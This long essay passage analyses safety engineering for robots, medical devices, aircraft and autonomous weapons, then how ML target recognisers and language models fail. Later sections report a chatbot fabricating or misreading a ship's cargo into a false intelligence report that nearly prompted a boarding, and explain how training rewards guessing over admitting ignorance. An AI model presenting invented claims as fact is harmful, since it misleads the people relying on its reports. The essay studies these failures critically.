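Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national register of workplace deaths and found 41 that involved robots over those 26 years. At least 24 of the victims died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In at least 32 cases the robot struck the victim while moving under its own power. Maintenance gives people a reason to be inside the safety fence, where their safety depends on whether they have switched the robot off.

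The count is uncertain. The register has no code for robots, so Layne searched for keywords such as "robot" and "driverless" and thinks he missed some deaths. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports that the same government institute, NIOSH, earlier counted 61 deaths over a period two years shorter.

Neither count of deaths comes with a measure of exposure, so neither gives a rate. Control Design's *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment* (2025) reports 393,700 industrial robots in US factories. If there had been that many in every year of Layne's study, 41 deaths would mean four per million robot-years, and NIOSH's earlier figures would give between six and seven. The US had fewer robots in those years, so the true rate was higher. Robots also spend most of their time with nobody in reach. The hours that people spend within reach of a live robot would therefore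 be a better exposure measure for comparison with weapons, but there are no national figures for those hours.

Newer data on injuries have the same gap. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims, including one for a death. Annual claims fell by 51 per cent over the period, and the researchers think better safety standards may have contributed. But they had no reliable employee counts to calculate rates, and Ohio also lost many factory jobs in those years. Where the records showed whether the robot had a cage, 69 per cent of claims involved robots without one. This would be evidence that cages prevent injuries only if uncaged robots accounted for much less than 69 per cent of the work done near robots.

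### The Therac-25 without its interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, did much the same narrow job as its predecessor, the Therac-20, but had fewer layers of protection. Its Canadian manufacturer, AECL, installed 11 of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machines gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries.

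The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays, which it produced from a much stronger electron beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place, it could hit the patient at almost full strength. The Therac-20 had separate circuits to monitor the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks to keep the machine within safe limits. AECL chose not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

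One of the Therac-25's software faults killed patients in Tyler, Texas. It took effect only when the operator made an entry within a very narrow time window, so the machines could run for thousands of hours without the fault appearing. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20 contained the same error, but that its hardware interlocks limited the consequences and nobody was hurt.

This is unusually close to a controlled comparison, because the two machines did the same task and had the same software fault, but only the older Therac-20 had the interlocks. The machines differed in other ways, and operators may have triggered the fault less often on the Therac-20. But the interlocks are a much better explanation for its safety than its range of tasks, which was no narrower than the Therac-25's.

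In a 1983 safety analysis, AECL estimated the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, but gave no justification for the figure. The company left software errors out of the analysis, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a small switch, modified it and claimed a 100,000-fold improvement in safety, but four more overdoses followed.

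The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe. It asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable, and AECL also added a circuit that shuts the beam off after a single pulse if the radiation is too strong. An FDA official wrote that he couldn't be certain anyone had found all the software problems, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. Leveson and Turner draw the lesson that designers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Leveson noted three decades later in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Such a backup may fail along with the program it is supposed to guard against.

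### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing's MCAS software had an even narrower job. The 737 MAX airliner had larger, higher-mounted engines than earlier 737s, which tended to pitch its nose up in some conditions. MCAS pushed the nose down to compensate. It could act on a reading from just one of the sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and two airliners crashed, killing 346 people (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020).

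MCAS did what its program specified with the data it received, so the software could count as reliable in a narrow sense. The protective layers around it were weak. According to AirInsight, the committee found that Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical and had expected pilots to handle any malfunction, although most of them did not know the system existed. This mistake in the hazard analysis left unprepared pilots as the main protective layer.

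Boeing had evidence that this layer was weak. Fortune (2020) reports that federal guidelines assume a pilot will respond within four seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation. Courthouse News adds that the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had received 216 reports of problems with the type of sensor involved. These reports show that a false reading was foreseeable, although a failure rate can't be calculated without the number of flights.

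The FAA required MCAS to take data from two sensors before the plane could fly passengers again, according to KSL's *US House report*. With two sensors, the computer can detect a disagreement and switch MCAS off. A plane in the air has no safe state as simple as a robot's, but MCAS does, because pilots can fly without it. Aircraft designers follow their own standards, not IEC 61508, but a function that can't tolerate a single sensor fault could not have met level 3 or 4 under the route described above.

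### The same measures on a weapon

A weapon designer can also start with a hazard analysis, but it is harder to complete. ABB could assign a frequency to the loss of cooling water because nobody was trying to make the pumps fail. An enemy looks for situations that the analysts left out, and can create several of them at once. Jamming a radio link, for example, may stop an operator from calling off an attack and also cut off the data that would have shown it to be a mistake. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the protective layers as if they were independent is least trustworthy in these conditions.

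An autonomous weapon's lack of an enclosure matters even more. Most of the robot-related deaths that Layne found occurred during maintenance, when people who normally stay away from the machine come close to it. A weapon used in a town always has people within reach, and most of them don't know it is there.

Air defences have no safe state, because holding fire leaves people open to attack. Some equally narrow weapons do have one. For example, an attack drone that finds no clear target can often fly home or crash in an empty field, and all that is lost is the chance to attack.

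Air defences nominally have several protective layers, but the crew often has to rely on the same radar and friend-or-foe query that it is supposed to check. Very few weapons have a safeguard like a relief valve, which works even if all the information in the control room is wrong.

### Boundaries, timers and self-destruct fuzes

Some weapons have a substitute for the fence around an industrial robot. The American procedures that Senator Gallego defended are meant to keep autonomous weapons within geographical limits. A software boundary confines the weapon but doesn't keep people out, so it protects civilians only if the commander knows none are inside. Commanders can lack that information, as at Minab, where the targeting database was years out of date. The weapon must also calculate its position correctly, which an enemy can prevent by sending false satellite-navigation signals.

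Time limits are harder to defeat, particularly if they are physical. A drone whose battery lasts half an hour can't attack anyone an hour after launch. But a time limit shortens how long each weapon operates without lowering its error rate, so an army that makes enough flights should still expect wrongful attacks. The main benefit is that a weapon won't keep searching after conditions have changed.

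States have agreed on a numerical target for scattered landmines, much like those in industry. The 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than one in ten may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. This backup is roughly comparable to a relief valve in industry. Neither feature protects a person who steps on a mine in the first week, when it is working as intended.

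The M85 bomblet suggests that test results can overstate how well a weapon would meet such targets in combat. If we treat its fuze and self-destruct mechanism together as a safety function that should leave no live bomblet behind, its failure rate of about 1 per cent in tests is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Its estimated failure rate of about 10 per cent in combat is at the very bottom of SIL 1, or below it.

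### Safety standards and machine learning

Learned software fits poorly into this system. The standards deal with software faults mostly by requiring people to write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code and test the result. Nobody writes a neural network's rules one by one, so reviewers have no such code to check. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 therefore advised against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at levels 2 to 4. In 2024 the standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report offering non-binding guidance, which classifies AI components by how far existing safety methods apply to them.

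Carchidi takes a stricter view, drawing on a 2025 report by the US National Academies. He argues that even the most capable learned models can't yet be trusted without supervision where failure would cause harm, because their results aren't guaranteed to be accurate and consistent. He wants the US government to spend $1.5 billion over five years on hybrids of machine learning and older, rule-based AI.

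Demanding guarantees goes too far, since ordinary software doesn't come with them either. IEC 61508 requires a low enough probability of failure, and Leveson and Turner warn that there is always another software bug. Consistency is also not enough, because a single-purpose recogniser with fixed weights can give the same wrong answer to the same picture every time.

Engineers can also avoid much of the problem by keeping learned software out of the protective layers. A strong enough fence stops a robot arm from hitting anyone outside it, and a separate interlock cuts the arm's power when the gate opens, whether the arm runs on a single-task neural network or a general-purpose model. A narrow task makes these protections easier to design because there are fewer hazards and the safe state is easier to define. A drone that chooses its own targets has no fence, so its safety depends much more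 on how well its learned software distinguishes a soldier from a farmer.

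## Single-task weapons that recognise targets by machine learning

Software built to tell soldiers from farmers usually does nothing else. It takes a picture and returns a label, so its range of tasks is about as narrow as the Phalanx gun's. But engineers wrote the Phalanx's rule, and anyone who has it can work out how the gun will respond to an aircraft approaching at 340 knots. A computer fitted the recognition software's rule to a large set of examples, and people mostly find out how it handles a new kind of picture by testing it.

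Most of the AI in today's weapons still follows hand-written rules, according to Cummings (2026) in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*. But systems that use machine learning to recognise targets are spreading, particularly in the war in Ukraine.

### How a network gets its rule

Engineers start with thousands of labelled pictures. Typical labels for these weapons are "military truck" and "person", according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. A neural network passes a picture's pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic and ends with one score per label. The arithmetic uses a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the right label gets the highest score more often.

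Write f(x) for the network's output on picture x, and y for the right label. With N labelled pictures, training tries to make the average penalty

(1/N) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where L grows as the output departs from the right label.

This sum has no terms for rifles, uniforms or gun barrels, so training can use any pattern in the pixels that lowers the penalty. Because other pictures have no effect on the weights, the recogniser's rule fits the N pictures but isn't guaranteed to work on any others.

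The same goes for the confidence figure that many recognisers attach to a label. A common method turns the scores z into percentages with the formula

confidence in label k = e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ).

If a classifier gives a picture scores of 4 for "tank", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "tractor", its confidence in "tank" is 94 per cent. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 also give 94 per cent, because only the differences between scores matter. A picture that matches every label badly can therefore get the same confidence as a clear picture of a tank. The percentages always add up to 100, even when the object is a combine harvester, which has no label.

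### Shortcuts that pass the test

If nearly all the missile launchers in a training set stand in forest clearings and nearly all the civilian lorries are on roads, a network can get a low penalty by responding to the launcher's shape, the clearing, or a mixture of both. The clearing is an incidental cue, meaning that it appears with the target in these pictures but has nothing to do with what makes the object a target.

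Ordinary testing is bad at exposing such cues. Colijn and Podar (2025) explain in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that developers commonly split one collection of data at random, train on one part and test on the other. Both parts then contain the same clearings, so a network that has learned to find clearings instead of targets passes the test.

A buyer also can't always tell from test scores which of two networks is more reliable. Training usually starts from random weights, so the same pictures and procedure produce a different network each time. Suppose two of these networks each label 960 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, but one relies mostly on the launcher's shape and the other mostly on the clearing around it. The first might still recognise nine in ten launchers parked in streets, and the second only one in ten. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification,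 because the data don't determine which rule a network learns. Testers could tell the two networks apart with pictures of launchers in streets, but they would first have to suspect that a network might be relying on clearings.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem that arises when developers train a recogniser on many kinds of landscape but check it only in temperate parts of Europe. Each round of adjustment then favours whatever works in Europe, and the weapon can get worse in the tropics even though its training covered them. The argument is plausible, though it is based on how machine learning generally behaves and not on measurements of any weapon. It implies that a long list of training environments is weak evidence that a weapon will work in all of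 them.

Some errors in demonstrations and experiments seem to come from incidental cues. In October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated software that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*. The article also describes an experiment in which a recogniser classified an apple as an iPod after researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it. Presumably most of the objects with that word on them in its training pictures were iPods.

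### When use differs from training

These shortcuts cause most trouble under distribution shift, which can take several forms. Targets can look different, as when snow falls or an army buys a new camera. This changes P(x | y), the probability of a picture given its label. The mix of objects, P(y), can change while each object looks the same, as when a drone moves from a front line full of tanks to farmland full of tractors. The correct label for the same picture can also change, which is a change in P(y | x). Colijn and Podar give new military uniforms and new legal definitions as examples.

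More varied training pictures can help a weapon handle changes in how targets look. They help much less if the targets change uniform after training, because the weapon was trained to recognise them by a uniform they no longer wear.

The best-known military example is an experimental US Air Force program to detect surface-to-surface missiles. Major General Daniel Simpson described it in the 2021 Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When it had to detect several missiles using data from a different sensor, pointed almost straight down, its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent".

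In this test, the program got three-quarters of its answers wrong while its average or typical confidence in them was 90 per cent. People often cite the result as a fall in accuracy from 90 per cent to 25, but the 90 per cent was never a measured accuracy. A commander who relied on it would have expected one mistake in ten identifications and got seven or eight. As the formula above suggests, a recogniser's confidence can stay high on pictures unlike anything in its training, so users can't depend on low confidence to warn them that conditions have changed.

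The test is limited evidence because Simpson gave no number of trials, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell which change lowered the accuracy. Air Force Times later described the 25 per cent as the program's accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson described only a test with changed data. Simpson blamed the training data and wanted the Air Force to continue with the technology. That is reasonable, but the right data are hard to get. An air force may have plenty of overhead images of Russian or Chinese missiles and hardly any from other angles, whereas a car company can film as many pedestrians as it likes. Developers partly make up for this with artificial images, but these differ from real ones in their own ways.

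Later figures are better but not reassuring. Air Force Times reports Pentagon data, first published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Air Force Times doesn't give the analysts' accuracy in bad weather, so the gap there could be wider or narrower. The software may also have improved a good deal since then. Even so, much as in the Air Force test, accuracy fell sharply when conditions changed, although the task was the same.

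### When targets are rare

Even with no shift in how things look, a good recogniser can be wrong most of the time it reports a target. Take a drone that examines 1,000 objects, 10 of them valid targets. Its recogniser detects 95 per cent of targets and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of everything else:

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true detections

990 × 0.01 = 9.9 false detections

About half of all its detections (51 per cent) are wrong.

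In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of objects that are targets, the share of detections that are right is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

Only d and f describe the recogniser, and π depends on where people send it. Here is the same recogniser in three places.

| Targets among 1,000 objects | True detections | False detections | Share of detections that are wrong |
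|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 10 | 91% |

The first row might represent an armoured column in open country, and the last a town with one military lorry in it. A maker who tests with a hundred targets in every thousand objects can accurately report that nine in ten detections are right, yet a buyer who uses an identical product where targets are much rarer can find that nine in ten are wrong.

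To bring wrong detections down to one in 100 in the middle row, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. Requiring two detections before an attack would have about the same effect if the errors on the two looks were independent. The drone would then find nine of the ten targets and make a false detection only about once in ten flights. But the second picture is usually a lot like the first, and the same network examines both. If half the false alarms come from something that persists, such as a tractor that looks like a gun from that side, about five of them will survive the second look, and more than a third of the remaining detections will be wrong. This is the common-cause problem of redundant channels again, because both looks depend on the same network weights.

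Changed conditions increase this effect. If fog lowers the detection rate to 60 per cent and raises the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent, the drone correctly identifies six targets and mistakes nearly 50 other things for targets.

### Deliberate deception

An enemy has good reason to hide its targets from a recogniser or supply it with false ones. Camouflage and decoys are much older than machine learning, but machine learning adds a new weakness. A change too slight or too odd to fool a person can fool a network, because the network may rely on a cue that no person would use. In one test on a road, also described by Popular Science, some tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign made a Tesla accelerate to 85 mph.

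Sources disagree about how well recognisers cope with camouflage in practice. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews with military officials and drone makers, says the software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets "because they are all still camouflaged". They may be talking about different products. But Matviyuk sells such drones and had no obvious reason to criticise them, so I would give his figure at least as much weight as the study's claim.

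If the recogniser misses a camouflaged tank, the weapon fails to engage and the attacker loses a drone. Deception can also cause wrongful engagements, either when someone makes an ordinary object look like a target or when soldiers disguise their equipment as civilian. Once soldiers use such disguises, the attacker will want to retrain the recogniser to classify more civilian-looking vehicles as targets, which is likely to raise its false-alarm rate.

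Ukrainian companies deal with a changing enemy by training small networks on small sets of pictures. According to CSIS, such networks run on cheap chips, and developers can update them quickly. That is a real advantage over slower military software. It also has a cost that is easy to overlook, because a retrained network is in effect a new one, and earlier test results may no longer apply to it. (Whether networks trained on much broader data cope better is a question for the comparison of specialist and general models.)

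### What cars got wrong on real roads

Armed forces publish little about how their recognisers fail in use. Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, therefore looks at self-driving cars, whose makers must report crashes to the US government. She sorts the crashes in California in 2023 into four groups:

| Cause | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Possible false detections | 50% |
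| Unexpected actions by others | 33% |
| Missed detections | 10% |
| Planning mistakes | 7% |

In the largest group, a car brakes hard for an obstacle that doesn't exist and is hit from behind. Nobody knows for certain what causes this, though shadows and low sun are suspected. According to Cummings, designers had anticipated missed detections and bad plans, but the two larger groups appeared only once the cars were on public roads.

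Phantom braking is only a possible cause of these crashes. Human drivers are struck from behind in about 30 per cent of their crashes, with no phantom obstacles involved, so some of the 50 per cent may also have ordinary causes. The share could rise even if the cars never braked for a phantom. If human drivers had 100 crashes, 30 of them from behind, a self-driving fleet that had the same 30 but avoided 40 of the other 70 would have 60 crashes, half of them from behind. Cummings's percentages show how the crashes divide up and can't be used to work out a rate per mile. The data are also three years old.

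Still, the comparison is useful, though it probably understates the risk of weapons. A false detection usually makes a car stop, which is fairly safe, but it makes a weapon attack. Cummings also points out that all the companies rely on remote staff to help cars that get into difficulty. A drone built to fly without a radio link can't get that help.

Her account of the second group includes a case in which recognition worked but someone was still badly hurt. In San Francisco in late 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car detected her and braked, but still struck her. It had no sensor to detect a person underneath it, so it then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. The system had correctly identified a pedestrian a moment earlier, but did not use that information when deciding to move. A weapon could make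 a similar error after correctly recognising a soldier who then drops his rifle, or a truck that a child then walks up to.

Cummings concludes that simulation alone can't reveal such failures and that governments need physical test ranges. She opposes a ban on AI in weapons, partly because so many civilian products use the same technology. Her evidence supports physical testing well, but a test range may not be enough. Companies found the phantom braking on public streets, among drivers who weren't part of a test, and armies can't run trials in a real town at war.

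### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Most of what other outlets report about the strike comes from a New York Times investigation published in August. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

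Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings, lists the clues from which the Ukrainian investigators inferred that the drones were autonomous. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted anything. Investigators also found Nvidia minicomputers on board. Their unencrypted memory held pictures of the terrain, which a drone could navigate by, and code that showed what kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

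On this account, people programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was supposed to find an aim point, probably the propane tanks. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and blew up near people sheltering below.

Headlines about an AI that killed three people run together three separate things that could have gone wrong.

- People chose the petrol station. Whether that was a lawful target depends on what it was used for and on the likely harm to those nearby, and no recogniser settled that question.
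- The recogniser may have worked perfectly. There is no report that it mistook a person or a building for a propane tank.
- The drone failed to get round a building, which is a navigation error. This is what determined where the explosion happened and so who died.

A perfectly accurate recogniser would not have saved these three people. It might have led to a different disaster, since a drone that hits propane tanks at a petrol station can also kill people standing nearby. Software can learn to label a propane tank but not a valid target, because whether a tank is a valid target depends on who uses it and who is near it.

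Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal one doesn't appear in the article. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) states the drone's autonomy as a fact and attributes to experts only the belief that these were the first such deaths Russia had inflicted. The autonomy is an inference. The lack of an antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering at the end, but weaker evidence that software selected the target, because a drone could also fly blind to a fixed point on a stored map. The code supplies much of the missing evidence, but it shows only what a drone was able to attack. Investigators would need a record from the drone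 itself to know what it had selected in the last seconds of the flight.

The description "fully autonomous" is also open to doubt. Under the US definition, an autonomous weapon selects its own targets. If the target was the petrol station, people selected it and the software only chose where to hit it, but if the target was a propane tank, the software selected it. The drone and the risk to people nearby are the same in both cases.

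The attack's failure rate is unknown. Some of the drones exploded and others came down largely intact, but there are no published totals for how many flew, how many hit their intended targets, or how many other people were in danger.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist in June 2026 about an earlier Ukrainian case. In 2024, he said, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut to search for targets and attack them with no link to an operator. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying "Everything it sees will be killed".

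The only published result is that piloted drones went to look afterwards and found what Kokhanovskyy called "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Nobody filmed the attacks through the drones' cameras, and we don't know what the remaining drones hit, if they hit anything. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) rightly adds "if true". Kokhanovskyy has an interest in the story, because he is developing a new autonomous system and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous final targeting. But the claim is also awkward for him, because it describes something the ban forbids.

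If the account is accurate, the drones hardly needed to distinguish between people. They were set to attack whatever they found, and only the launch crew's choice of where to send them protected civilians. Landmines also depend on placement, but they stay dangerous for much longer than a quadcopter, whose battery runs out the same day.

The test was apparently never repeated. That may be because keeping people involved works better militarily, as one academic inferred, but the Ukrainian ban would explain it just as well.

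### What the hit rates from Ukraine measure

In Ukraine, however, learned software has one large and fairly well-supported advantage, which is that it keeps working when jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone. This often happens in the last stretch before the target, where the drone flies low. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage a target from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Units that used to send eight or nine drones at a target can often send one or two instead.

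These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial. They are roughly consistent with each other, since a unit would need about seven drones per hit on average at a 15 per cent success rate, and between one and two at 75 per cent. But both sets of numbers may come from the same people, so their agreement is weak evidence. CSIS also describes the improvement as "three to four times", which fits only the upper end of the old range; an increase from 15 to 75 per cent would be fivefold. It adds that precision is not very high, and that commanders expect a hit within a "reasonable radius". I think the improvement is large, but I wouldn't rely on its exact size.

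More importantly, the hit rate measures how often a drone reaches its target. In most of these drones a person still chooses the target and the software only steers, so the hit rate is almost no evidence of how well software would choose targets. In a hypothetical set of 100 attacks, pilots might choose the wrong target twice and software 20 times, yet both could have the same hit rate.

| | Drones that reach a target | Valid targets hit | Wrongful engagements |
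|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot picks and steers | 15 | 14.7 | 0.3 |
| Pilot picks, software steers | 75 | 73.5 | 1.5 |
| Software picks and steers | 75 | 60 | 15 |

Nearly all the military gain comes from letting the software steer. Also letting it choose the target makes things worse on both counts, if its choices are really that much worse than the pilot's. If the software chose targets as well as the pilot does, the last two rows would be identical.

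Defenders of greater autonomy can fairly reply that the middle row isn't always available, because a pilot can hand over only while the link still works. According to CSIS, the software can lock on to a target from about one kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres, and from two kilometres at best. If jamming cuts the link further out than that, the attacker must either let the software pick the target or not attack. The Russian drones without antennas seem to be one response to that problem.

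Human performance is not that good either. The Pentagon's analysts were wrong about one object in six, presumably while not under fire, and drone pilots are often tired, frightened or new to the job. International Business Times reports that developers think self-targeting drones can be more precise than remote pilots under battlefield conditions. That could well be true of steering. A fair test of target choice would give pilots and software the same objects under the same jamming and count both kinds of error, but the makers have not published one.

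The case is strongest where valid targets are common, distinctive and far from anything that resembles them. Interceptors that attack other drones are a good example, since few civilian objects fly like an attack drone over a front line. Matviyuk makes a similar point about large offensives against equipment that isn't camouflaged. In both situations, π in the base-rate formula is high. A commander can raise π by choosing where and when to launch, without improving the recogniser. Over a town, where π is low, Matviyuk's company and the other Ukrainian makers that spoke to Military Times leave the final decision to strike to an operator.

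## How general-purpose models fail

A target recogniser chooses from a small set of labels, so its makers can at least list every wrong answer it could give. Nobody can do that for a language model, because it can produce any statement that people can put into words. If developers connect it to other programs, it can also take actions.

### Invented facts in fluent sentences

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its network scores every token in its vocabulary as a continuation of the text so far, and the formula that turns a recogniser's scores into percentages turns these into probabilities. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the weights to reduce the penalty

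−log P(next token | all the tokens before it)

over an enormous body of text.

This penalty does not measure whether the text is true. "The ship is carrying tractor parts" and "The ship is carrying centrifuge parts" are equally good English. If nothing in the model's training or in the text it has received shows which is true, it can give both a substantial probability, and the program picks one. A false statement produced this way is called a hallucination. It reads just like a true one because the model writes both by the same process.

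Later training can encourage guessing. Suppose developers reward a model with one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, which beats admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer costs c points, guessing pays only when the chance p of being right satisfies

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c).

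If a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses nine and declining to answer scores zero, the model should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. But developers train one model for many uses, and a penalty that suits someone identifying a target would make the model useless to someone who wants ideas for a story.

Users could partly protect themselves if a model's stated confidence showed which answers to doubt. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this at Princeton on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran the models as agents, using software that let them use tools and take actions, and after each task asked the model how confident it was that it had succeeded.

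They measured the calibration and discrimination of agents' confidence. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds at about 80 per cent of the tasks on which it reports 80 per cent confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that reports 80 per cent confidence on every task and succeeds at 80 per cent of them has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its user can't tell from its confidence which fifth of the work is wrong. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on one of the two sets of tasks but not on the other, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

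### The report on a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that a chatbot's error had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which relays CNN's story, a special operations analyst used a chatbot that spring, during the war with Iran, to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and produced an assessment that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this assessment into a standard intelligence report, which the officers who received it treated as ordinary intelligence.

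Four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Officials called off the operation shortly before it was due to start, after they looked at the report more closely and found that AI had helped write it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

The whole account comes from CNN's anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not comment. CNN couldn't establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. Which kind of chatbot it was may matter little, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff", according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is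 one source's opinion. Some retellings also exaggerate, such as TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, whose headline mentions "nuclear arms on board" although CNN's sources described components.

It is also unclear whether this was a hallucination in the strict sense. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* states that the chatbot made up its conclusion, but the chatbot may instead have misread an ambiguous entry in the manifest or repeated a mistake in one of the intercepts. Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) points out that CNN's report doesn't show exactly how the analyst used the AI. In any of these cases, requiring every claim to come with the passage it relies on would have given readers something to check.

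The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. A reader may be cautious about an answer that visibly comes from a chatbot, but once the analyst had put it in the standard format, it looked like any other report. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident and harder to see the origin of the data. People can make such errors without a chatbot, as the outdated entry behind the Minab strike shows.

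One incident isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, but with heavy use, even a low rate could produce many errors. According to TechRadar, the Department said more than 1.3 million personnel had used its GenAI.mil service and had written tens of millions of prompts in five months. If there were 30 million prompts and one in a million led to a false report that reached commanders, there would have been 30 such reports in that time. Nobody has said this chatbot ran on GenAI.mil, so the calculation only shows how rare serious errors would have to be at that scale. One of CNN's sources said hallucinations of this type had not been isolated cases within the intelligence community.

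### Different answers to the same question

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a chatbot's choice of tokens. At zero, the program always picks the most probable one. Rabanser and colleagues used zero wherever they could to remove this source of variation, though reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, don't let users change the setting. The agents' results still varied between runs.

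At least part of the explanation is rounding, which also moved the Patriot's range gate at Dhahran. A computer that rounds after each addition can get slightly different totals if it adds the same numbers in a different order. A busy server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change that order. If two tokens have almost the same score, the tiny difference can change which one ranks higher. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two runs can then produce entirely different outputs.

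The Princeton researchers ran each task five times. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants with work that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline customers. (τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24.) If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)².

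| Successes in five runs | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

The score measures only repeatability, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. Even so, scores were low for all 15 models. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem.

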